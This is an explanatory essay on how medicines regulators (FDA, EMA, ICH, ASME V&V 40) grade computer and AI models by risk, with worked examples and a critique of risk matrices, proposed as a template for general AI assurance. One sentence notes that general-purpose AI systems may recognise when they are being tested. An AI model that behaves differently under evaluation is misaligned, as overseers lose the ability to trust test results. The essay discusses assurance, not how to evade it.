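# Risk-based model credibility in medicines regulation as a template for general AI assurance

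## How medicines regulators came to grade models by risk, and why AI assurance takes an interest

Risk-based credibility assessment is a method for deciding how much evidence a computer model needs before a regulator relies on its results. Drug and medical device companies use such models, for example to choose a dose or predict whether an implant will break, and submit the results to regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The regulator expects more evidence when the model's output has more influence on the decision and when a wrong decision would do more harm. People who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) must also decide how much evidence is enough before anyone relies on a model that nobody can check completely.

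Medical devices show why nobody can check a model completely. Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues (2021), in *In silico trials*, describe a model that predicts how bone changes around the stem of an artificial hip. Engineers can compare the model with strain measurements from a synthetic bone under controlled loads on a laboratory bench. But they want to use the model to make predictions about living patients, whose bones vary in shape and tissue and carry many kinds of load. Some of the important quantities may be too deep in the body to measure. More bench tests help only up to a point, and after that somebody has to judge whether the evidence is good enough for the decision.

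A chatbot poses the problem on a larger scale. Its developer can test it on many thousands of questions before release and still cover only a tiny part of what users will ask. Users will also use it for tasks the developer never thought of.

### Terms from the two fields

The chatbot is an example of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task, so its users rather than its maker decide most of its uses. It usually runs on a foundation model, a large trained model on which companies build many different products. A fault in one foundation model can therefore appear in both a coding tool and a customer-service line.

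Assurance means giving others justified confidence that a system is safe or fit for a purpose. A developer's own confidence is not enough, even if it is well founded, because nobody outside the company can inspect it. One way to provide assurance is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting.

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for drug companies, defines credibility as trust, based on collected evidence, in the performance of an AI model for a particular context of use. The question of interest is the specific question or decision that the model helps to address, and the context of use is the model's stated role and scope in addressing it. For the hip model, the question of interest might be whether a new stem will stay fixed in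 the bone for ten years. The context of use would then state what the model predicts, what data go into it, and which other evidence, such as a clinical study, will bear on the answer. The sponsor is the company or person that submits evidence on a medicine to a regulator.

Under this definition, a model is credible only for a particular use, so a sponsor that has shown a model to be credible for one question has to demonstrate credibility again for the next.

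### From metal implants to medicines

Mechanical engineers were the first to work out how to grade models by risk. Viceconti and colleagues recount that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set up a committee on models of medical devices in 2010, when simulation was already standard practice in many other industries. Between late 2015 and 2016, the US Congress and the European Parliament both urged their regulators to allow evidence from simulations. ASME did not publish its standard, V&V 40, until 2018, so politicians were pressing for the use of models before there was an agreed way to judge them.

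V&V stands for verification and validation. Verification checks that the software solves the model's equations correctly, and validation compares the model's predictions with the real world. The central rule in ASME's *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018) is that a model's credibility should be in proportion to how much people rely on it for a decision and to the consequences if that decision is wrong. The standard prescribes no particular tests and contains no formula for credibility, and the person applying it must assess credibility using "sound engineering judgment".

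The subcommittee that developed V&V 40 considers its own standard general enough for other disciplines, but some of the detail suits only models built on governing equations. For instance, engineers verify a program by running it on problems whose exact solutions they know, but a model that has learned from examples has no such equations to solve.

FDA built on the V&V 40 standard in its 2023 guidance for device makers, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*. FDA scientist Pras Pathmanathan explained in the agency's 2024 webinar on the guidance that V&V 40 assumes engineers will validate a model with well-controlled bench tests. Such tests suit a model of how much a metal implant heats up inside an MRI scanner, where clinical data would be very hard to get, but they work less well for software that simulates an individual patient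 or for a virtual population that represents the people who will receive a device. FDA therefore set out eight categories of evidence, including comparisons with animal and clinical data, and deliberately did not rank them.

Pathmanathan also advised companies to keep the question of interest narrow, asking, for example, whether a device resists fatigue fracture under the worst loads that engineers expect rather than whether it is safe. The guidance does not state how much credibility any type of submission needs, and FDA decides this case by case.

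FDA's device guidance covers only first-principles models, which start from known laws such as Newton's. It excludes machine learning and other AI, where the model is derived from data. If a company combines the two in a hybrid model, the guidance applies only to the first-principles part.

By then FDA's drug centre was already receiving submissions with AI components. It saw more than 500 between 2016 and 2023, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, and a discussion paper the agency published in May 2023 drew over 800 comments. The draft guidance followed in January 2025. It covers AI models that produce information for regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, such as models that predict how a drug moves through the body or process reports of side effects once the drug is on the market.

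FDA credits V&V 40 for the ideas in the draft's first three steps, in which the sponsor defines the question of interest, defines the context of use and assesses the model risk (a rating that combines the model's weight in the decision with the harm a wrong decision could cause). It doesn't credit V&V 40 for the later steps, in which the sponsor describes the training data and tests the model. FDA seems to have written those steps, which cover the evidence, largely anew. So the part of the method that frames the decision has already moved once, from physics to machine learning.

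FDA's draft excludes drug discovery. It also excludes uses that only save labour, such as help with writing a submission, as long as they do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. Company staff probably use general-purpose chatbots most often for these excluded tasks, so the draft mainly covers models built or adapted for one job.

The fourth document comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings regulators and drug-industry associations together to write common guidelines that each regulator then adopts. Its guideline M15, published in Europe as EMA's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), covers the use of modelling and simulation to turn data and prior knowledge into evidence about a drug. Its list of methods includes AI and machine learning alongside older ones such as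 statistical models of how drug levels vary between patients. ICH, too, acknowledges V&V 40 as the source of some of its concepts.

M15 covers general principles and leaves out the technical details of building a model. A sponsor with a machine-learning model therefore has a finished international text on how to frame the assessment, but FDA's advice on how to describe the training data is in a draft.

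### Legal status

None of the four documents binds a sponsor. ASME's standard is voluntary, though FDA formally recognises it. FDA describes its guidances as its current thinking, and a sponsor may take another approach if it satisfies the statutes and regulations, which are binding. A sponsor that ignores the advice therefore still has to convince the agency in some other way. ICH likewise presents M15 as general recommendations.

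FDA's draft on AI for drugs has less standing than the others. FDA marked it "Not for Implementation" and asked for comments within 90 days. No final version appears in FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, whose latest entries date from 20 October 2026. *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*, in Drug Discovery News, also lists the draft as pending.

| Document | Models it covers | Status |
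|---|---|---|
| ASME V&V 40 | Physics-based models of medical devices | Voluntary standard, published 2018 |
| FDA device guidance | First-principles models in device submissions, without machine learning | Final since November 2023, non-binding |
| FDA draft on AI for drugs | AI models that produce evidence for decisions about drugs | Draft since January 2025, non-binding even if FDA finalises it |
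| ICH M15 | Modelling and simulation in drug development, including machine learning | FDA guidance since 3 June 2026 (non-binding); in effect in the EU since 23 July 2026 |

EMA and FDA give different dates for the adoption of M15. EMA dates the decision by ICH's regulatory members to 29 January 2026, while FDA's notice *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026) places the regulators' endorsement in February.

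On 14 January 2026, FDA and EMA also released a much shorter joint text, which sets out ten principles for using AI to generate evidence about drugs (FDA, 2026). FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* (2026) gives each principle a sentence or two. The agencies want a well-defined context of use, with validation and oversight in proportion to that context and the model risk. They also want developers to assess the complete system, including how people work with it, and to re-evaluate it periodically. The law firm McGuireWoods points out in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* that the principles are not formal industry guidance. They are too brief to settle a dispute over a particular model, but they show that the two agencies share the main ideas of the method.

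Readers who look up these texts on FDA's website will see the term "super intelligence". A presidential order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to use "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI", and FDA (2026) began to do so in new public documents on 16 November. Its main page on the subject is now headed "FDA and Super Intelligence". The order defines the new term as the same technologies that US law already calls artificial intelligence, so it covers even a small machine-learning model that predicts drug levels. In writing on AI safety, however, superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than any human.

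The change puts no new duty on sponsors. FDA's earlier documents remain in effect as written, and the agency will update the wording of each at its next substantive revision. If FDA finalises the draft on AI for drugs, the final version may well have "super intelligence" in its title.

### The question for general-purpose AI

Developers of general-purpose AI can already produce plenty of test results, but they and their critics have no agreed way to determine how much testing a given decision calls for. The medicines method is an attempt to provide one. It also makes disagreements easier to locate, because under M15 a sponsor has to justify every rating of low, medium or high, and an unconvinced reviewer can dispute a particular rating and the reasons for it. A model with little influence over a minor decision needs only modest evidence, so a company can save its effort for the models that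 matter more.

The method is hard to apply to general-purpose AI because all four documents begin with a stated question and context of use, and the later steps depend on both. ICH, in the text that EMA published, warns against reading model risk as a danger inside the model, since the rating applies to the model's use for one question. Governments and the public tend to ask developers of general-purpose systems whether those systems are safe. Pathmanathan called this kind of question too broad even for a single implant. Developers cannot simply narrow it by listing the contexts of use, because users decide most of them after release.

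FDA has met this difficulty with medical devices that use generative AI. In 2026 it asked for comments on a competency-based approach to these devices, the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society reported in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Competency assessment means judging a system by testing a sample of its skills, much as examiners do with physicians, instead of testing every use.

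General-purpose systems also make the method harder to apply in other ways. Some act on their own, some may recognise when they are being tested, and developers keep changing them after release. V&V 40 covers physics-based models of medical devices and does not address these problems. Some parts of its method may need a fixed context of use and others may not, so the question is which parts still work for a model that was not built for one job.

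## How a model's risk is rated

The first three of the seven steps in FDA's draft on AI for drugs cover the question of interest, the context of use and the model risk. FDA illustrates them with two invented cases, Drug A and Drug B, but stops both at step 3 because the right evidence depends on details of a development programme that an invented example cannot capture.

### Drug A and Drug B

Drug A is still in trials and can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after dosing so that staff could watch for it. Data from those trials showed that some participants were at low risk. For a new study, the sponsor wants to use an AI model to identify such participants, who would go home after dosing and be monitored as outpatients. The question of interest is which participants are at low enough risk to do without inpatient monitoring.

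Drug B is an injectable medicine in commercial production, sold in multidose vials. Before releasing a batch, the manufacturer must make sure that the volume in the vials is correct, among other properties. It wants an AI system to judge the fill level from images of every vial, so the question of interest is whether the vials meet the volume specification.

Without AI, a doctor could sort the participants and a technician could measure the vials. In step 2, the sponsor explains what the model will contribute, which FDA divides into the model's role and its scope. For Drug A, the model's role is to sort participants into low-risk and high-risk groups from their baseline characteristics and laboratory values. Its scope is the whole decision, since nothing else determines who goes home. For Drug B, the role is to detect wrong volumes from the images. The scope is narrower because the manufacturer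 also measures the volume in a representative sample of vials from each batch before release.

In step 3, FDA rates the model's influence by comparing its contribution with that of the other evidence. Influence is high for Drug A, where the model is the only evidence, and low for Drug B, where sample measurements are also available. The decision consequence, meaning the harm a wrong decision could do, is high in both cases. A participant whom the model wrongly sends home could have the reaction where nobody can treat it properly. A wrongly filled vial could lead to medication errors, for example if a nurse cannot draw up the labelled amount or combines several vials for one dose. FDA therefore rates the model risk as high for Drug A and medium for Drug B.

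FDA combines influence and consequence in a matrix, where the rating rises from low to high as either factor increases. It attaches no numbers to the levels. The rating rests on the expertise and judgement of the sponsor and the agency. FDA strongly encourages sponsors to discuss the rating early, which can reveal a disagreement before they pay for the wrong tests.

### What the rating leaves out

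In a footnote, FDA tells sponsors to judge the decision consequence from the question of interest alone, regardless of how they use the model. The consequence for Drug A would be just as high if a panel of doctors sorted the participants instead of the model. For Drug B, the sample measurements lower the model's influence but don't change the consequence.

This rule stops a sponsor from counting the same safeguard twice. It also means that a sponsor who wants a lower rating for the same question has to rely less on the model. Relying less can lower the rating only so far, since the model's influence in the Drug B case is already low and the model risk is still medium.

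Engineers rate models of physical devices in the same way. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* applies ASME's V&V 40 standard to computer simulations of the plates that surgeons fix to ribs. The study covers two contexts of use, both with a medium consequence. The model's influence is high in the first and medium in the second, so the first has a higher risk rating.

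Like ICH, FDA states that model risk is "not risk intrinsic to the model". It defines model risk as the possibility that the model's output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. But neither of the two factors used to rate this risk measures how often the model is wrong, so an accurate model and an inaccurate one get the same rating if they do the same job.

The sponsor rates the model's risk before testing it for that job, when its error rate is still unknown. The rating reflects what is at stake if the model errs, and the tests then have to show how often it does.

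A model's rating can also change when its use changes, even if the software stays the same. Suppose a doctor examined every participant in the Drug A trial and treated the model's output as one input among several. The model would make as many errors as before, but its influence would be lower. By the same reasoning, a general-purpose chatbot has a separate model risk for each question that people use it to answer.

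### How ICH M15 differs

ICH M15 combines the same two factors but is more explicit about the scale. In the text that EMA published, the sponsor rates influence, consequence and model risk as low, medium or high and justifies each rating in writing. Influence should generally be high if the model is the only support for the decision, and may be medium or low if considerable evidence comes from elsewhere. Drug A would get the same ratings under M15 as under FDA's draft.

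When sponsors rate the consequence, M15 asks them to consider how severe the harm could be and how likely a wrong decision is to cause it. FDA recommends the same in its footnote, but its discussion of Drug B does not estimate how often a misfilled vial would hurt someone.

The documents differ when one factor is high and the other is low. FDA's rating for Drug B falls in the middle. Under M15, the more influential of the two factors may determine the rating, and the sponsor explains why in the justification.

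M15 covers modelling in drug development, so a manufacturer would probably not file an assessment of a factory camera under it, but its rules can still be applied to Drug B. A cautious reviewer could rate the model risk high because the consequence is high. The manufacturer could answer that medium is enough because the camera only supplements the sample measurements. Both ratings fit the text. A low rating would be harder to defend, because ICH wants the rating to rise as either factor rises.

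The manufacturer could also dispute the consequence rating. If nurses nearly always notice a short vial and open another, harm is less likely, and medium might be fairer. The manufacturer could make this argument to FDA as well. The same camera with the same safeguards could therefore have a medium or high model risk, depending on which document applies and who fills in the form. This matters because the rating determines how much evidence the sponsor must produce.

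ICH's *Example of Assessment Table* (2026), part of the training material for M15, gives an example of a justification. A company sells a drug for a chronic disease at a dose of 4 mg per kilogram of body weight, given intravenously every four weeks. It wants to add a fixed dose to the label, which would be more practical and leave less room for calculation errors. Regulators would typically expect a clinical study, but the company proposes instead to simulate drug levels in light and heavy patients with a model built on its earlier trials.

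ICH rates the model's influence as medium, because the simulations and the existing clinical data both contribute significantly to the answer. For the consequence it considers efficacy and safety separately:

- **Efficacy:** Patients might get too little of the drug. But in the mid-stage trial, 95% of patients stayed within the target range even at half the exposure of the final trials. ICH rates this consequence as low.
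- **Safety:** Patients might get too much. The mid-stage trial went up to double the usual exposure without any serious adverse event. Data at the top of that range were limited, however, so rare serious harm remains possible, and ICH rates this consequence as medium.

The overall consequence and the model risk are both medium. ICH stresses that the ratings are only illustrative and do not show what regulators would accept. A reviewer who disagreed with the safety rating could ask, for instance, whether enough patients had the higher exposure.

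M15 also includes model impact, an element that FDA's draft lacks. Model impact is the extent to which the sponsor's plan departs from what regulators normally expect. It is high in the fixed-dose example because the company would skip the usual clinical study. Model impact is not used to determine model risk.

Eglovitch (2025) reports in *Europe's pharmaceutical industry wants more clarity on ICH's modeling guideline* that the consultancy Pharmetheus and the research contractor Parexel struggled to separate the new term, model impact, from model influence in the draft of M15. The draft had defined impact as the contribution of the model's results in relation to regulatory expectations, which sounds much like influence. The final text is clearer because it refers to the distance from the regulatory standard.

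In *Model qualification and relief from regulatory review*, Marshall uses an illustrative table based on the draft to separate a model's influence from its impact. The model supplies the primary evidence in every column, so its influence is always high. Its impact is high until regulators qualify the model, then low as long as the sponsor stays within the agreed scope. Model risk can therefore be high even when regulators know the model well, and low for a very unusual model if little depends on it.

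### Expected harm

Neither FDA nor ICH reduces the rating to a formula, but the reasoning behind it is close to this one:

*expected harm = chance of a model error × chance that the error reaches the decision × chance that the wrong decision causes harm × size of the harm*

Model influence roughly corresponds to the second term, and decision consequence to the last two. The first term, the chance of a model error, is not part of the rating, and the sponsor must estimate it by testing.

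This example uses invented numbers for Drug A to show how the terms work together. Suppose 1,000 people take part in the trial and 50 of them are at high risk. The model misses 10% of the 50, so it wrongly classifies five people as low risk. The model's output alone determines who goes home, so all five do. If one in five high-risk participants has the reaction, the sponsor should expect one of these five to have a life-threatening reaction outside the hospital.

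Now suppose a nurse reviews everyone the model selects to go home and catches 80% of the high-risk people it missed, so only one of the five goes home. The expected number of reactions outside the hospital falls from one to 0.2, or one reaction in every five trials of this kind. The sponsor could get the same result without the nurse by improving the model until it missed only 2% of high-risk participants.

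The error rate has to measure the dangerous kind of error. A model that sent all 1,000 people home would be correct for 95% of them but miss every participant who needed to stay.

### Why a second check must fail independently

The nurse in this example catches 80% of the people the model missed. In practice, a sponsor is more likely to know the nurse's catch rate for high-risk participants in general, and the two rates can differ greatly.

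Suppose the nurse, reviewing all 50 high-risk participants, would recognise 40 and overlook ten. If the nurse's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the nurse will catch about four of the five people the model missed. But the nurse may be looking at the same laboratory values as the model, in which case both would miss a high-risk participant whose values look normal. In the worst case, the nurse overlooks all five people the model missed and they go home, even though the sponsor could truthfully report that the nurse recognises 80% of high-risk participants.

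A second check lowers the model's influence only to the extent that it catches the model's errors, which it can do if it fails for different reasons than the model does. Neither FDA's definition of influence nor ICH's includes this condition. Both compare the weight of the model's output with the weight of the other evidence, and that evidence can weigh heavily in a decision even if it fails in the same cases as the model.

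*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes how engineers rate hazards under ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles. The highest ratings bring requirements so strict that a single component can hardly meet them. Engineers may divide the job among several subsystems with lower ratings, but the subsystems have to be independent, redundant and diverse so that one cause cannot disable them all.

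FDA calls the volume measurement for Drug B "independent verification", which seems fair because glare on the glass might mislead a camera but would not affect a direct measurement of the volume. However, the manufacturer measures only a sample.

Suppose a manufacturer measures 50 vials from a batch of 10,000. If a worn nozzle has underfilled 5% of the batch, the sample has a 92% chance of including at least one bad vial. If only ten vials in the batch are bad, the chance is about 5%. Sampling is therefore a good check for faults that recur throughout a batch but a very weak one for isolated faults. The camera is almost the only safeguard against a single bad vial, so it is hard to justify rating its influence as low.

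The fixed-dose example has a different weakness. The company relies on clinical trials to show which drug levels are safe and effective, and on the model to predict which levels the fixed dose will produce. If the model gets the levels wrong for very heavy patients, the trials cannot reveal the error, because every participant received a dose based on body weight. The trials do suggest that a moderate error would do limited harm, since most patients would still benefit at half the usual exposure. In the formula, that lowers the consequence but not the influence. ICH's medium rating for influence fits its own definition of the term as weight in the decision, but a reviewer who asked how many of the model's errors would affect the decision would probably rate it as high.

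The same question arises when a company uses one chatbot to check another's answers. If both run on the same foundation model, the checker may accept the mistakes that the first chatbot tends to make. The company would have to test the checker on those mistakes before claiming that the checker reduces the first chatbot's influence.

### Criticism of risk matrices

Safety engineers, armies and governments used risk matrices long before medicines regulators adopted one for models. A risk matrix usually combines how often something goes wrong with how bad it is. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examines their mathematics and finds that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can give the same rating to risks of very different size, and can even rate the smaller risk higher.

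Krisper retells an example from Cox and colleagues that uses a matrix from a US military standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating, but an ounce counts as a negligible spill, so the first leak scores medium overall and the second scores high. Yet the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

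FDA's matrix uses influence where these grids use frequency, so Cox's results do not automatically apply to it. The structure is similar, though, and the expected-harm formula can show whether the same faults appear. This test needs cut-offs, and the ones used here are invented. Influence is low if fewer than 10% of the model's errors reach the decision, medium from 10% to 50%, and high above that. Consequence is low if 1,000 wrong decisions injure fewer than one person, medium from one to ten people, and high above that. The table applies these cut-offs to four imaginary models.

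| Model | Errors that reach the decision | Injuries per 1,000 wrong decisions | Influence | Consequence | Injuries per 1,000 model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12% | 1.5 | Medium | Medium | 0.18 |
| Q | 45% | 9 | Medium | Medium | 4.05 |
| R | 60% | 2 | High | Medium | 1.2 |
| S | 8% | 200 | Low | High | 16 |

P and Q are in the same cell, but an error by Q does on average more than 20 times as much harm as an error by P. R has more influence than Q and the same consequence rating, so its model risk should be at least as high, but its errors do less than a third as much harm as Q's. S is by far the most dangerous of the four, yet it has the same ratings as the camera for Drug B, which FDA placed at medium risk.

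The table also leaves out how often a model is used, so one that sorts 1,000 trial participants could get the same rating as one that sorts a million patients.

Cox found that matrices do worst when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that the more severe events are rarer. A matrix can then be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. The blog Eight to Late (2009), in its account of the paper, notes that this pattern is quite common, since many situations combine frequent small problems with rare large ones.

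Something similar may well hold for models in medicine. A careful company gives a model little influence where a mistake could kill and more where a mistake would do little harm. Many of its models would then have one low rating and one high one, as with Drug B. FDA wants sponsors to determine the two ratings independently, which means judging each without regard to the other, but the ratings can still be correlated across a company's models.

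The ratings also depend on who makes them. According to Cox, different users may reach opposite ratings of the same risk. Krisper gives an example from the car standard, whose exposure scale separates situations that most drivers meet a few times a year from those that an average driver meets once a month or more. It is unclear where a situation met six times a year belongs. A hazard that drops from the highest safety level to the next one down may need only half the development effort, which gives carmakers a reason to choose the lower rating. Drug sponsors have a similar incentive in borderline cases.

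The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* defends matrices as a quick way to see which issues matter most, without giving senior managers too much detail about minor ones. Talbot, a risk practitioner, replied that the only consequence table in Cox's paper is a poor example and that the paper has no proper descriptions of likelihood levels. On this view, Cox showed what is wrong with badly designed matrices. Better descriptions would help two reviewers agree on a rating, but they would not narrow the cells, so P and Q would still share one.

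*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments, with 2,699 participants in all, on how well people read matrices. Some participants saw invented flood risks in a matrix and others read about them in a short text. The matrix was not always better than the text. People understood it better when the labels on the axes grew as steeply as the risks, for example 1, 5, 25 and 125 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The participants were reading ratings that others had made, so the experiments provide little evidence about how well experts assign ratings.

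Sutherland and colleagues also note that most published criticism concerns matrices with numbers on the axes, and that there is little research on purely descriptive ones. FDA and ICH use descriptive matrices. These have no numbers to compare, so nobody can calculate how often they rank two models in the wrong order. This makes their errors harder to find, but not necessarily rarer.

The better defence of the medicines matrix is that it is used for a more modest task. Cox's criticism is most damaging when an organisation ranks hundreds of hazards by colour and spends its money in that order. A drug sponsor rates one model for one question and then discusses the rating with a regulator who can reject it. Cox concludes that people should use matrices with caution and carefully explain the judgements embedded in them, and M15's written justifications do at least the second.

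Krisper would rather drop matrices and have assessors estimate a range for each quantity. For Drug A, the sponsor might estimate that the model misses between 5% and 15% of the 50 high-risk participants, and that the nurse catches between 60% and 90% of those the model misses. Between 0.25 and 3 participants would then wrongly go home. This range is more informative than the word "high", and the calculation shows which estimate the sponsor should improve first. But before any testing, the sponsor may have little basis for either estimate, while it can already see that a model that decides alone has high influence. M15 does not prevent a sponsor from giving the rating first and adding the numbers to the justification later.

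## How the rating decides what evidence is required

Someone has to turn a rating of "medium" into a list of work, including how many tests the sponsor should run. The medicines documents offer two ways to do this. ASME's V&V 40 divides credibility into separate factors and gives each one a scale of increasingly demanding activities. FDA's draft on AI for drugs lists what a sponsor should describe and measure, and leaves the sponsor and the agency to discuss how much is needed.

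### The graded factors of V&V 40

Santiago, Butakoff and colleagues (2022), in *Design and execution of a verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification plan*, count 13 credibility factors in the standard, some of which have sub-factors. They fall into three groups:

- **Verification** covers the software and its arithmetic. Besides testing the code on problems with known solutions, engineers estimate the numerical error in their own simulation, for example by dividing the simulated object into smaller and smaller pieces until the result stops changing.
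- **Validation** covers the comparison with real measurements. Its factors include the model's assumptions and inputs, the number and variety of the samples that engineers test, and how closely the predictions agree with the measurements.
- **Applicability** is how far the test results carry over to the conditions in which people will use the model.

Each factor has between two and four grades. In its webinar on the device guidance, FDA showed the scale for the number of samples in a bench test:

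| Grade | Number of test samples |
|---|---|
| a | One |
| b | Several, but too few to be statistically relevant |
| c | A statistically relevant number |

A single sample shows only whether the model matches that sample. Several samples show roughly how much samples vary, and with enough of them engineers can estimate that variation with a stated confidence. A company with a low-risk model might settle for grade a, while a high-risk model would normally need grade c. But ASME leaves the choice to the company, which has to defend its grade for each factor.

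More rigour in one place does not always make a model more credible. Viceconti and colleagues point out that a more complex model usually needs more input values, and some of these may be very uncertain. They recommend aiming for a model rigorous enough for its context of use.

### A simulation of rib plates

*Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* shows the grades in use. Two researchers simulated a standard bench test in which rollers bend a titanium plate. They asked whether plates with 10 or 12 screw holes would perform as well as the existing eight-hole plate, with the simulation as the only evidence. They also asked whether the model could predict the performance of plates already curved to fit a rib, but bench tests of the curved plates would provide most of that evidence. The question about extra holes therefore had the higher risk rating.

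The researchers graded 23 factors and sub-factors. They did the same work for both questions, at the level the extra-hole question required, because an activity that earns a higher grade also satisfies the lower ones. The two questions differed only in their acceptance criteria, the performance levels a model must reach. The simulation had to come within 5% of the measurements for the extra-hole question and within 10% for the curved-plate question. The study took both limits from V&V 40's scale for comparing outputs.

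| Factor | What the researchers did | Grade | Top grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical code verification | Compared the software's output with an exact solution | c | d |
| Number of test samples | Tested several plates, too few for statistics | b | c |
| Number of test conditions | Tested one condition | a | c |
| Rigour of the comparison | Included the uncertainty of both simulation and measurements | d | d |
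| Relevance of the tests to the context of use | Tested cases that the context of use partly covers | c | d |

The researchers bent five eight-hole plates and excluded one that slipped. The other four had an average stiffness of 57.65 newtons per millimetre, and the model predicted 58.93, about 2% higher. The largest error among the five properties they compared was 4.7%, so the model met the 5% limit. For the curved plates, the largest error was about 7%, within the 10% limit. The model predicted that extra holes would change the plate's performance by less than 0.2%.

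The model did less well on a stricter check, which requires the error to be smaller than the combined uncertainty of the simulation and the measurements. Two of the five properties failed, but the researchers accepted them because the errors were still below 5%. They also say they lowered the goals for the number of samples and test conditions in proportion to the available evidence. This reverses the method, in which the risk sets the goal and the goal determines what evidence to collect.

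The context of use made the simulation stand-alone evidence, but nobody had bent a plate with 10 or 12 holes, and the researchers conclude that this test would be needed before the simulation could serve that role. The question was also easy to answer with the model. The standard test keeps the rollers the same distance apart however long the plate is, so extra length beyond them could hardly affect the result.

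Santiago and colleagues had similar trouble with a model of blood flow through a heart with an implanted pump. They rated the model's influence as low, because animal and clinical tests would follow, and the consequence as high, because a wrong pump speed could kill. That gave a risk of 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and they chose medium goals for most factors. They met or exceeded every goal, but their goal for the number of test samples was the lowest grade. They relied on existing laboratory data with only one run for each of six settings, and assumed an error of 10% to allow for the missing repeats.

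The model agreed best with the experiments at the middle pump speed and less well with the pump off or running fast. The simulations took about three weeks on a supercomputer, equivalent to more than 100 years of work for a single processor core. Both studies show that engineers can carry out a graded assessment, but also that reaching every goal means little until a reviewer has checked how the goals were chosen.

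### What FDA put in place of the grades

FDA's draft on AI for drugs keeps V&V 40's question of interest, context of use and model risk, but drops the graded factors. In step 4, the sponsor writes a credibility assessment plan, and FDA lists what it should contain. The sponsor describes the model's inputs, outputs and architecture and explains why it chose this approach. It also describes the data used to train and tune the model, how developers labelled them, and why they are relevant and reliable. It then explains how it will test the finished model on separate data. FDA wants a confidence interval with every performance estimate, and if a person will work with the model, the sponsor should test the two together.

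This list keeps parts of V&V 40 and adds questions about training data. Sponsors still check their code for errors and still have to show that the test data apply to the context of use. They compare the model's answers with those of a reference method, such as a diagnosis by specialists, instead of with a bench test.

The amount of work still depends on the rating. FDA may ask for minimal information about certain low-risk models, and for everything on the list and more about high-risk ones. The acceptance criteria should also be stricter when the risk is high. But FDA gives no numerical threshold for any rating, such as a required accuracy, error rate or sample size. Its examples, Drug A and Drug B, stop at step 3, so they do not show what a high rating would mean in practice.

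It makes sense to leave out the numbers, because a model that is right 95% of the time might be fine for one purpose and deadly for another. But leaving out the grades as well makes evidence harder to judge. With V&V 40, a reviewer can object that a company reached grade b on a factor where the risk required grade c. With FDA's list, two sponsors could fill in every heading, one with a test on 50 patients and the other with a test on 5,000, and the draft would give a reviewer no scale for comparing them. In its own device guidance, FDA keeps the scales and asks companies to define grades for each factor and choose a target based on the risk assessment.

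ICH M15 lies between the two. The version EMA published keeps verification, validation and applicability as headings but does not grade them. Sponsors set their own "technical criteria" in advance and explain how these match the model risk. Whatever the rating, every model must meet the accepted standards for its type. ICH also encourages sponsors to validate models on independent data, and considers this essential in some cases.

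### Steps 4 to 7 of FDA's draft

The plan in step 4 should at least state the question of interest, the context of use, the model risk and the proposed tests. FDA encourages sponsors to discuss the plan with the agency before they start. An early version can be brief, and the sponsor can add details after the agency responds. In step 5, the sponsor carries out the plan. In step 6, it writes a credibility assessment report with the results and any departures from the plan. The sponsor and FDA agree on whether the sponsor submits the report or keeps it until an inspector asks for it.

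In step 7, the sponsor and FDA determine whether the model is adequate for its context of use. If either finds that the evidence falls short for the level of risk, FDA lists five possible outcomes. The draft does not illustrate them, but for Drug A, where the model decides which trial participants can go home after dosing, they might look like this:

1. The sponsor lowers the model's influence by adding other evidence, for example a nurse's review of everyone the model would send home.
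2. It tests the model more rigorously or adds development data, such as records from more participants who had the reaction.
3. It introduces controls to reduce the risk, perhaps by having participants stay in a hotel next to the hospital.
4. It changes the modelling approach.
5. It rejects or revises the context of use, for instance by using the model only to decide who needs extra monitoring in hospital.

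Unlike the other options, adding other evidence requires no change to the model, and the same test results may then meet the requirements for a lower rating. This is reasonable only if the nurse catches the model's errors.

Collecting more data or changing the approach gives the sponsor another attempt at the test, which raises the risk that an inadequate model passes by luck. Suppose a sponsor tries ten versions of a model, none of them good enough, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is about 40%. If the sponsor reuses the same test data, its developers may also start to adjust the model to those data. FDA's draft asks sponsors to explain any overlap between development and test data, and to report departures from the plan. A reviewer should also want to know how many versions failed.

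### How many clean tests a claim needs

The sponsor still needs to know how much testing would support a given error rate. The statistical calculation is simple in the best case, when the model never fails during the test.

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

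*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run of this length would happen less than 5% of the time. A bound of 1 in a million requires 3 million clean trials. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4,700 trials to support a bound of 1 in 1,000.

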